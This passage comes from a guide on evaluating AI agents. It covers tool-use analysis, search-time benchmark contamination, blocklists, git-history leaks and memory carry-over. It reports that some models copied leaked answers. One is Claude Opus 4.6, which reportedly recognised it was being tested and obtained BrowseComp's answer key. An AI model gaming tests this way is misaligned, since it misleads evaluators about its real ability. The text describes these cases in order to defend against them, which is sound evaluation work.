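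How strongly the setup pushes the agent to use the tool may also affect the result. Two studies by Jarmak's team tested whether a retrieval tool helps. In one, the agent did slightly better with the tool, and in the other, the plain baseline did better. The studies differed both in how they chose tasks and in their rules on whether the agent had to use the tool, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

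Removing tasks without calls is compatible with the rule of analysing every run by its assigned regime, because it answers a narrower question. The full set shows the effect of tool access across the benchmark, while the reduced set concentrates on tasks where the agent has a use for the tool. The safest way to build the reduced set is to run pilots, drop unsuitable tasks from both arms, and then collect fresh results. One pilot may not be enough, because an agent that ignores a tool once may well call it next time. Qwen3-8B switched between calling and not calling on 45% of the molecule items when only the wording changed.

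Jarmak also insists that the exclusion rule depend on observed use of the tool and be declared before anyone looks at the outcomes. To see why, suppose a useless tool is tested on 100 coding tasks, and by chance the agent passes 25 only with the tool, passes 25 only without it, and gets the same result either way on the other 50. The evaluator looks through the 25 tasks the agent failed only with the tool, finds 12 where it never called the tool, and drops them as uninformative. The tool now appears to help, with 25 wins to 13 losses, a gain of nearly 14 percentage points on the remaining 88 tasks. If the agent also made no call in 12 of the 25 wins, a rule fixed in advance would remove those too, leaving 13 wins and 13 losses.

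*CodeNib* (2026) compares two ways of giving coding agents information about a codebase, and it shows how to report results for a subset of tasks. The researchers settled on their analysis before running 30 tasks three times in each arm. Requiring complete usage records left 21 tasks, and requiring every run to finish left 14. They report the 14 separately and warn that this subset "does not replace the all-task comparison".

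## Keeping benchmark answers out of search results

Search-time contamination occurs when a model retrieves material derived from a test, such as its questions or answers, while taking that test. This can happen when a model searches the web for evidence about a question, because most popular benchmarks are public and people copy their questions and answers onto dataset sites, forums and study guides.

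Training contamination, an older problem, occurs when a model's training data includes the test. The model may then have the answers in its weights, which can raise both its tool-closed and tool-open scores. Search-time contamination raises only the tool-open score, so it inflates the regime gain. It is also easier to deal with, because the evaluator can usually see in the logs which pages the model opened, block them, and ask the question again.

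### Test answers on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search products on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, then checked the logs for copies of these benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The products retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam, and gave that one instead.

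On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the leaked questions than on the others. The leaked questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Because both runs used the same questions, this drop is much better evidence than the 20-point gap that the copies on Hugging Face had helped.

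If the drop was 15 percentage points, it amounts to about 13 of the 84 exam questions that leaked to Sonar Pro, or 0.5 percentage points on the full 2,500-question exam. That effect is small, but it could still matter when comparing models with similar scores.

The 3% figure isn't a reliable estimate for other systems. The check detected only addresses that contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, so it missed copies on other sites. But Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models with their own search tools almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because those tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

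Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores only modestly, so most of the benefit of search came from other sites. Limiting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Leaked answers on other sites may explain part of that drop, but the date limit also removed legitimate pages.

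### Three grades of leakage

A page about a benchmark doesn't necessarily contain its answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three grades of leakage and gives a detector for each, but validates only the detector for explicit answers.

| Grade | What the search returns | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
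| Benchmark metadata | An address associated with a benchmark | Matching against a list of sites and keywords | Not measured | Not measured |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Longest stretch of text shared with the question, relative to the question's length | Not measured | Not measured |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page | 94.87% on MedQA, 100% on Medbullets | 83.33% on Medbullets |

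Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real leaks, and recall is the share of real leaks that the detector flags. The precision on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, corresponds to 37 correct flags out of 39. The recall estimate is much less certain. The detector flagged only ten search steps in all of Medbullets, another set of exam questions, so the estimate rests on at most 12 real leaks, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 98%.

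The metadata detector is very broad. Its keywords include "question" and "test", so in a medical benchmark it could presumably flag a page about blood tests.

Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open model that records its full search history, on six medical benchmarks. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent and the number of questions for which the detector found an explicit answer.

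| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Questions with an explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.00 | 91.28 | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 91.96 | 94.86 | 42 of 544 (7.7%) |
| MedMCQA | 72.47 | 87.34 | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 28.45 | 40.61 | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 15.44 | 24.83 | 3 of 149 (2.0%) |
| Medbullets | 73.15 | 76.17 | 9 of 298 (3.0%) |

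These counts limit how much of the gain from search can be due to explicit answers. On MedXpertQA, search added 12.2 points but the agent found explicit answers to only 0.9% of the questions, so unless the detector missed a great many leaks, nearly all the gain came from something else. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, search added 14.9 points and a quarter of the questions leaked, so leaks could in principle account for the entire gain.

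A high leakage rate may inflate a score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaks and legitimate evidence together added only two points.

The leak rate also depends on what the search tool covers. Valyu, a commercial agent that favours curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed, Wang and colleagues report leaks on 65 of 100 questions in one part of their paper and 78% in another. But PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract with the question, so an agent that finds the abstract is arguably taking the test as intended.

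### Comparing leaked questions with the rest

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure comes from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi Deep Research scored 24.83% on the full set and 20.78% on the 77 questions whose searches returned no benchmark-related web address, a difference of 4.05 points.

This subtraction assumes that the two groups of questions are equally difficult, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86.12% on questions with benchmark-related search results and 90.24% on those without. The same subtraction would give an inflation of −2.9 points, as if contamination had lowered the score. More likely, the groups differ in difficulty. An agent may search longer on hard questions and therefore find more benchmark pages, just as search looks harmful when a model uses it mainly on hard questions. If people copy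 easy questions online more often, the subtraction could instead overstate the inflation.

The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam is also weak. The agent answered 16 of 77 questions correctly in one group and 21 of 72 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It found explicit answers to only three questions, which could have added at most 2.0 points to its score.

Comparing results within each question avoids the difference in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19.25% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 79.45% just after. This increase overstates the effect of finding the answer, because the study counts an agent that hasn't yet proposed an answer as wrong, so some of the increase comes from the agent proposing its first answer.

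Without a rerun, we can only guess how much the leaks inflated the agent's MedMCQA score. The agent answered 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly. If it would otherwise have matched its overall score without search, it would have got about 367 right, and the leaks added 5.4 points to its total score. If it would have matched its 84.37% on questions with only benchmark metadata, the leaks added 2.5 points. Rerunning the 507 questions with the leaked pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did on their benchmarks, would have measured the inflation for about $30 at the study's average cost per question.

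### The BrowseComp correction

Anthropic published a correction of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, it reported that the model, with helper agents, had solved 86.81% of BrowseComp's 1,266 problems. By March, an improved detection pipeline had flagged 11 of the solutions as unintended. Anthropic blocklisted the leaked sources and reran those 11 problems, and the model solved 8 of them. The table shows the score under three treatments of the flagged problems.

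| Treatment of the 11 problems | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as correct | 1,099 | 86.81% |
| Rerun with the leaks blocked | 1,096 | 86.57% |
| Count all as wrong | 1,088 | 85.94% |

The rerun gives the best estimate of what the model would have scored without the leaks. Counting all 11 solutions as wrong would have penalised the model for eight problems it could solve legitimately. But all 11 had originally counted as correct, so the rerun could lower the score but not raise it. A fairer procedure would also rerun any problem the model got wrong after finding leaked material.

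Anthropic used a stricter rule for the model working alone, marking three flagged solutions as wrong without rerunning them. This lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The published advantage of using helpers is therefore 2.84 points, but it would have been 2.21 points if Anthropic had applied the stricter rule to both configurations. An evaluator comparing two configurations should treat leaks the same way in both.

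The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that in two of 1,266 benchmark problems, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained its answer key.

### Blocklists and transcript review

A blocklist is a list of sites or pages that a search tool may not return or open during a test. The system card for Claude Opus 5 includes the blocklists Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. The harness converts each web address to lower case, removes the slashes and blocks the address if it contains any listed pattern. For BrowseComp, it also blocks any page whose text contains the word "browsecomp".

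These lists need constant maintenance. The one for Humanity's Last Exam grew from 27 patterns in the Opus 4.6 card to 54 in the Opus 5 card five months later. Some patterns cover a whole site, such as Hugging Face, while others cover a single page, such as a Hacker News discussion. One covers part of the shopping site AliExpress, which few evaluators would think to block before seeing it in a log.

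A blocklist can miss a copy of a question posted at a new address if the page doesn't name the benchmark. It can also block unrelated pages. For example, the pattern "hf.co", Hugging Face's short address, also matches any address that contains "hf.com".

Transcript review catches some of the leaks that get past the list. Claude Opus 4.8 read every transcript from Opus 5's runs with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and Anthropic marked answers with confirmed leaks as wrong. Review also misses some leaks. An improved pipeline found three more for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, lowering its score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Blocking a page later doesn't help if the agent has already saved the answer in persistent memory.

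Benchmark developers' own defences don't stop other people from republishing a test. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to their files on Hugging Face and contain a canary string, a unique marker that lets AI companies filter the test out of their training data. Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other users had uploaded, some with the canary string removed.

Blocklists take the least effort of the defences described here, and they are the only one that lets the model search the live web, so they suit tests of finished products. But evaluators can use them only if the search tool accepts them. Han and colleagues ran their filtering experiments on Perplexity's products because the other companies' APIs offered fewer filters.

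### Frozen document collections

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by replacing the web with a fixed set of documents, so that every model searches the same material in every test. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built such a set for BrowseComp, with 100,195 documents.

To build the document collection, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting web pages. It failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers couldn't download all the pages for another 137. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the documents supported every part of each remaining question. This left 830 questions, about two-thirds of the original set. They may not be representative, since o3 or a student had to find complete evidence for each one.

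The evaluator must still choose a retriever, the program that ranks documents for each query. The table shows percent accuracy with no search, with the keyword-matching method BM25, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches documents by meaning.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
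| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 and trailed it by 8.1 points with the better retriever. The documents, questions and search prompt were the same in both comparisons, so the ranking of these two models depends on the retriever. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search, between its two scores on the frozen collection.

Accuracy also depends on how much of each document the model can read. The standard setup returns the first 512 tokens of five documents. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. In a supplied-report condition, where the researchers put all the supporting documents in its prompt, it reached 93.5%. Most of its failures in the standard setup therefore came from not finding the evidence.

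A frozen collection does not stop a model from answering from memory if it saw the answers in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp, since both did unusually well without search. Unlike the web, the collection contains only text, and about 5% of its documents are evidence for at least one question. It is good for comparing how well models search under equal conditions, but not for predicting how a product will perform on the live web.

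Publishing a collection like this can itself spread the answers. The *BrowseComp-Plus* paper prints one question with its answer as an example, and Anthropic's blocklist for BrowseComp includes the paper.

### Questions about recent events

If the facts behind a question are newer than a model's training data, the model can't have memorised them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies this idea to 335 questions in the style of BrowseComp. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. The benchmark leaves out widely reported events because companies may add them to a model soon after they happen.

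Without tools, every model tested answered fewer than 2% of the questions. On the original BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% without tools. That figure counts a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, so the score for a single attempt would have been lower. Even so, it shows that stored knowledge can contribute a lot to a high BrowseComp score.

With search on, the eleven models scored between 14 and 36 points lower on the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp* than on BrowseComp, and some changed rank. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%) but trailed it on the new questions (33.9% to 37.6%). People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The paper attributes the models' lower scores to being unable to rely on stored knowledge. BrowseComp answers that have leaked onto the web could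 also contribute to the gap.

In one of the paper's experiments, six models could search the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection, but every supporting document had been removed. They solved an average of 6.2% of questions in four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. A blocklist that removes real evidence along with the leaks can therefore push a model well below its tool-closed score.

Questions about recent facts take a lot of work to write, and the facts don't stay recent. For *LiveBrowseComp*, one person wrote each question, three others tried to solve it, and the developers dropped it if any of the three succeeded within 30 minutes. The benchmark appeared in May 2026, which is also the knowledge cutoff Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5, released that July, so some of the facts may already be in that model's weights. The questions are also on Hugging Face, so evaluators need a blocklist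 for this benchmark too.

A later edition will have different questions, so its scores won't be directly comparable with those from the first. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model found an answer or already knew it should run each edition with and without tools, and test all the models on the same edition at about the same time.

### Future information in forecasting tests

Search results can also leak the answers to forecasting tests. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so evaluators often use questions whose outcomes are already known. They ask the model to forecast as if on an earlier date and limit its search to pages from before then. A page that reveals the outcome spoils the test as thoroughly as a page derived from the test itself.

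El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 such questions, retrieving roughly 100 pages per question on Google and slightly fewer on DuckDuckGo. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. An agent that reads only a few pages per question would see fewer leaks.

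Leaks got through the filters in several ways:

- A missile database first published in 2017 had later entries covering launches up to 2023.
- An article from 2016 carried a "related articles" box with news of a launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had happened.

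The order of search results can also reveal later events, even if every page in the list was written before they happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that ranked US-related results highly. The date became famous in the US only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

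Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the predicted probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with leak-free documents and 0.108 with documents containing major leaks.

The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is close to a worst case. The experiment used only 93 questions, each with at least one page that revealed the answer, and gave the model the leaked pages without the harmless ones around them. In an ordinary test, the leaks would be mixed with many other pages, and some questions would have no leaks. The result for leak-free documents also shows that legitimate search hardly helped this model.

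Choosing recent questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. A collection saved before the outcome is a better solution. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket against a saved copy of Reddit, and lets the model read only posts written before a cutoff set for each question. It compares the model's forecast with both the outcome and the market price at the cutoff. However, a model limited to Reddit can't consult most news sites or official statistics.

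### Fixes in repository history

Many coding benchmarks ask an agent to repair a real bug in an old version of a project. Programmers usually store such projects in Git, which records each saved change as a commit. If the test environment includes commits made after the bug was reported, the agent can look up the actual repair.

An agent can find benchmark answers without internet access. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that the public environments for SWE-bench Pro may still contain later commits, even though the visible files are from the right date. It proposes running the agent once in the official environment and once in a copy with identical files but no later history. If the later commits don't affect performance, the two scores should differ only by chance.

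In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same leak in some environments of SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repairs in several programming languages. They removed the later commits before testing any agents. They also blocked all network access except the connection to the model, so that agents couldn't look for the repairs online.

Another approach is to leave the history in place and forbid the agent to read it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web fetching and two Git commands, `git log` and `git show`. Where the harness can't disable these commands, the researchers mark a successful run as failed if its log contains either of them. This check is easy to apply, but it penalises an agent that looked at the history for an innocent reason, and it misses other ways of reading the same commits. The researchers acknowledge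 that the ban on web fetching can also handicap the agent, because some bug reports link to pages or images it needs.

An agent can find the fix for a benchmark bug through web search or in the repository's history, so blocking only one isn't enough. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the agent searched the history for the bug's issue number, found the commit containing the fix, and copied it almost line for line. The study's own harness deletes the history and leaves the agent with a single commit.

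Deleting the entire commit history is the safest option, because an older commit to a different file may already contain the fix. But programmers routinely consult a project's history, and an agent that learns from earlier fixes is doing what a good programmer would do. An evaluator who wants the test to resemble ordinary work can keep the commits made before the bug report, remove the later ones, and check whether any of the remaining commits contains the fix.

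## Controlling what a system remembers

An agent that keeps notes can carry material from one test question to the next, even if the evaluator has blocked every leaked page. The usual error bars on a benchmark's average score assume that the answer to one question doesn't depend on which questions came before it. Persistent memory breaks that assumption, so the order of the questions can affect the score unnoticed.

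Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, describe such a memory with an update rule:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *ŷ*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

Here *M*ₜ is the memory when task *t* begins, *x*ₜ is the task, *ŷ*ₜ is the system's answer and *f*ₜ is any feedback it receives. Each of these can alter a later answer. One question may contain the answer to another, and the system may remember a wrong answer and later treat it as fact. The starting memory, *M*₁, may hold a user profile. If the profile says the user is a nurse, the model may answer a question about drug doses differently. Profiles can also affect flattery and refusals, which need separate tests.

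Incorrect feedback can cause a system to remember failures as successes. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined web agents that save lessons from past tasks after another model judges whether each attempt succeeded. On shopping tasks, 52.9% of the "successes" in the Gemini agent's memory came from failed attempts, as did 59.5% of those in the GPT agent's. Across all tasks, the Gemini agent referred to at least one retrieved memory more than 95% of the time and the GPT agent more than 75%, so a misjudged attempt had many chances to influence later ones.

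### Three memory regimes

An evaluator can control memory in three ways, and each supports a different claim.

| Regime | Memory at the start of each question | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Empty, apart from any history that belongs to the question | Performance without help from other questions |
| Fixed | The same saved contents every time | How well the system uses those contents |
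| Accumulated | Whatever the system saved earlier in a set sequence | Performance while learning from that sequence |

In the reset regime, the evaluator creates a new memory store for each question, loads any history the benchmark supplies for it, asks the question, and deletes the store. In a consumer app this may require a new account. If the reset works, the questions are independent again and their order shouldn't matter.

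In the fixed regime, the evaluator builds the memory once, saves a copy, turns off writing to memory, and restores the copy before each question. Memory systems store information in different formats, so the evaluator has to decide what to keep the same across them. The evaluator can give every system the same finished notes, which tests how well it reads them, or give every system the same raw conversations and let it write its own notes, which also tests how well it writes them.

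For the accumulated regime, every system starts empty and works through the same tasks in the same order, one at a time. Running tasks in parallel would change which memories exist when each task begins. The evaluator should also save copies of the memory along the way, because Dong and colleagues' measures need them. Online accuracy is the share of tasks that the system gets right as it goes through the sequence. Hold-out accuracy is its score on separate questions, using a frozen copy of the memory. Backward transfer is the change in accuracy when the system repeats earlier tasks after *k* more updates:

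BWT(*k*) = average over *t* of [Acc(*x*ₜ; *M*ₜ₊ₖ) − Acc(*x*ₜ; *M*ₜ)]

Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Backward transfer can be positive simply because the memory now contains the solution to that task, so hold-out accuracy is much better evidence that the system has learned something general.

Forgetting compares the best result on a task so far with the latest one:

*F*(*k*) = average over *t* of [highest Acc(*x*ₜ) from *M*ₜ to *M*ₜ₊ₖ − Acc(*x*ₜ; *M*ₜ₊ₖ)]

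This measure of forgetting can never be negative, so random variation in the answers always pushes it up. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) ran a small Gemma 4 coding agent twice under identical conditions without memory, and 19% of the tasks changed outcome. If half of those changes were from right to wrong, an evaluator who tested each task twice would measure about 9.5% forgetting in an agent that has no memory. To correct for this, an evaluator can do the same calculation on an agent without memory and subtract the result from the forgetting measured in the agent with memory.

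### A worked check for carry-over

A hypothetical test has 40 questions in 20 pairs. One question in each pair asks for a year, such as the year of the Morvay ferry's last crossing. The other mentions the year and asks for a name, such as who owned the ferry when it closed in 1987. The evaluator runs the test in two orders, first keeping memory throughout and then resetting it before each question.

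| Run | Year questions right | Name questions right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory kept, year questions first | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 45% |
| Memory kept, order reversed | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 65% |
| Reset each time, year questions first | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 45% |
| Reset each time, order reversed | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 45% |

An evaluator who used only the original order would conclude that memory has no effect, since the system scores 45% with or without it. Reversing the order adds 20 points, because the system then reads the years before it has to supply them.

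The last two rows test whether the resets worked. If the reversed order still scored 65% after the resets, something would have survived them, such as a server-side conversation or a second store that the evaluator didn't know about.

With a random order, a name question has an even chance of coming before its partner, so the average score over many shuffles would be 55%. This is a fairer summary than either fixed order, but it doesn't show the cause. The evaluator can find it by grouping the year questions by whether the name question came earlier or later. The system answers 80% of them correctly when it came earlier and 40% when it came later.

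Reversal alone misses some kinds of carry-over. A system that improves with practice will do better on late questions in both orders, so the two totals may match. To detect practice effects, the evaluator can compare the results for each question when it came early and when it came late, or compare the whole sequence with the reset runs.

Real scores would not match as neatly as the 45% results do here. If 19% of answers changed between identical runs, about eight of the 40 would change, and the total would typically move by about three questions. Chance could therefore easily produce a gain of three, though probably not a gain of eight, so each order needs several runs. *One Run Is Not Enough* tested whether reminding an agent of its last finding helped. The agent solved 29 of the first 48 tasks with the reminder and 25 without it. After 98 tasks, the data were consistent with anything from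 an 8-point loss to a 6-point gain.

### Runs that retrieved their own answers

Carry-over can also come from an earlier run of the same benchmark. Son, Han and colleagues (2026) found this in their own system, in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. Several agents work together on a question, store their reasoning and search the store when the next question arrives. On a rerun, the system retrieved its previous conclusions. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored entry. On the dataset whose questions shared the most names, scores rose with each successive run in all six groups of runs that should have been equivalent. Correcting the problem lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228.

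Son and colleagues recommend searching the memory store with the test questions before the run starts. If a match is close enough for the system to retrieve, the memory is contaminated. An evaluator who can't search the store directly, as with most consumer products, has to rely on planted phrases and other probes for hidden memory.

They had also made the opposite mistake in their earlier comparisons, where the system saved its reasoning but never read it back, so neither the "memory" runs nor the "no memory" runs used memory. Because a memory store that was never connected looks the same as one that was disabled, they now check both that recall works when it is on and that it stops when it is off.

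Other differences between the two conditions could easily have been mistaken for an effect of memory. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, memory appeared to add 37 points because the researchers had fixed a fault in how answer letters were read in only one condition. With the fix in both, the gain was one point. The memory condition also ran first in all eight pairs of runs, while the servers became about 3.5 times slower over several days. Twenty questions were abandoned in the runs without memory and one in the runs with memory, and it is impossible to tell from the records whether memory or timing was responsible. Alternating which condition ran first would have avoided this problem.

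After the corrections, memory raised accuracy by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +4.6. Son and colleagues argue that a test like this was very unlikely to detect a benefit, because each question comes with its own evidence and clearing the store between conditions removes the only closely related memories. The system could retrieve any memory for only 24% of the questions. They conclude that a memory gain on a benchmark of independent questions is more likely to be an artefact than a real effect. This argument is persuasive for remembered facts but less so for remembered methods, because a sequence of commands that worked on one task may help on another of the same kind.

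### The same tasks in different sequences

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that save lessons as well as facts in *AgentStream*. They gave three models five ways of learning from past tasks and tested them on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. They compared three arrangements. In the isolated arrangement, each benchmark had its own memory. In the sequential arrangement, the agent worked through the benchmarks in a fixed order with a single memory. In the interleaved arrangement, tasks from all six benchmarks arrived in random order. The table gives average scores, in percent, for two models and two methods. ACE adds lessons to the agent's prompt, while A-Mem stores linked notes and retrieves those that seem relevant.

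| Model and method | No memory | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 45.8 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ACE | 63.9 | 67.0 | 66.6 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.4, A-Mem | 45.8 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, A-Mem | 63.9 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 64.8 |

Claude leads by 18.1 points without memory. With memory, its lead ranges from 14.4 points (A-Mem, interleaved) to 22.1 (ACE, sequential), although the models and tasks are the same. Researchers comparing two models with memory therefore need to report both the memory method and the task sequence.

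The averages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5.4's rise with A-Mem from 47.7 to 50.4 comes entirely from Tau2, a set of customer-service conversations, where its score went from 50% to 76% with standard deviations of 36 and 22 points across three shuffles. Without Tau2, its average falls from 47.2 to 45.3. Yan and colleagues also report that isolated memory beat no memory in 34 of 45 comparisons, by an average of 1.37 points. This is weaker evidence than 34 independent wins would be, because the no-memory scores have no reported spread and seem to come from a single run of each model, and one unlucky run would make all 15 comparisons for that model look better.

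The best task order differs between systems. With *LifeMem* (2026), a method for reusing past experience, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.13 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.63 when the order was random. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 48.02 with grouped tasks and 44.34 with random order. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) found the reverse for a system that saves time by predicting what an agent will see next. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, its predictions were right 38.0% of the time when similar tasks were grouped and 42.4% when tasks were shuffled. Without memory, accuracy barely changed with the order, so most of the difference must have come from stored memory.

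Repeating an evaluation with the tasks in the same order every time gives too small an error bar, because it misses the variation that comes from task order. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation on ALFWorld of 1.8 from task order and 1.1 from randomness in the model's output. If the two sources are independent, task order accounts for nearly three quarters of their combined variance.

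Freezing the memory after a sequence of tasks doesn't remove the effect of task order. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the training tasks, froze the resulting memory, and tested each version on the same programming problems from HumanEval. For two existing memory methods, the scores still varied with the training order. A frozen memory is only one of many that the system could have written, so the evaluator should build several.

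Carry-over between tasks can happen without changing the total score. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) ran a coding agent through the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with each project's tasks in historical order. They tested four memory configurations and a baseline without memory, running each four times. Every configuration scored within 0.4 percentage points of the baseline's 72.95%, while the baseline's own runs ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%.

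A second model read the logs to judge what each retrieved memory had done. It found 194 entries that had helped the agent in the runs with Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and stores them. All 194 came from earlier tasks in the same run, which is direct evidence of carry-over. But most of the memories the agents received were irrelevant. Across the four configurations, there were 71 attempts in which an agent with memory solved a task that the baseline had failed all four times, and only six included a helpful use of memory. A task that goes from failure to success is therefore poor evidence of carry-over unless the log records what the agent used. The judgements come from one model, which also saw the correct repair for each task. The tasks were run in only one order, so the results can't be used to measure how much the order mattered.

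### MemDelta: changing one component at a time

Resetting the memory prevents carry-over, but two memory systems may still differ in other ways. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) tried to compare them one component at a time. Wang took the questions from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about a user's past conversations. Each question has its own history of about 50 chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens. For every question, Wang created an empty memory store, loaded the history, built the prompt, collected the answer and had GPT-4o-mini mark it right or wrong.

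The seven strategies differ in how they give the model the history. Several use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) so that a search can find passages similar in meaning to the question. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

| Strategy | What the model receives | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The question alone | 500 | 2.2 |
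| Random passages | About 5,000 tokens chosen at random | 500 | 3.2 |
| Own notes | Notes of up to 4,096 tokens that the model wrote after each session | 100 | 42.0 |
| Plain retrieval, MiniLM | The ten passages closest to the question | 500 | 47.2 |
| Plain retrieval, OpenAI | The same, with a different embedding model | 500 | 53.4 |
| Full context | The entire history | 500 | 49.8 |
| Mem0 | Facts that Mem0 extracted from the history | 88 | 72.7 |

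The two control conditions show that the model can't guess the answers and that extra text alone doesn't help. The two plain-retrieval strategies share the same code, passages, prompt and answering model, so the gain from 47.2% with MiniLM, a small open embedding model, to 53.4% with OpenAI's must come from the embedding model. For a question about the length of the user's commute, MiniLM found a passage that mentioned an hour each way, while OpenAI's model found the one with the correct answer, 45 minutes each way. But OpenAI's model scored 5.4 points lower than MiniLM on questions about what the assistant had said, a difference of only three questions out of 56.

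Mem0's 72.7% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table, because it covers only 88 questions from two of the benchmark's six types. Of these, 68 concern something the user said in a single session, and the other 20 draw on several sessions. On the same 88 questions, plain retrieval scored 61.4% with MiniLM and 73.9% with OpenAI's embeddings. Comparing Mem0 only with the MiniLM version would have suggested that Mem0's design adds 11 points. Plain retrieval with OpenAI's embeddings got 65 questions right and Mem0 got 64, which is effectively a tie. Mem0 also took about two hours and at least $0.50 to process each history, compared with about a minute and one cent for plain retrieval.

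The 90% interval for the difference runs from 10.8 points in favour of plain retrieval to 8.4 in favour of Mem0, so the tie doesn't show that the two are equally good. Mem0 also used a different OpenAI embedding model, so the comparison changed two components. Wang left out twelve other Mem0 runs that crashed, which may have helped Mem0 slightly. The sample had no questions about dates or about facts that changed over time, where extracting facts might help most.

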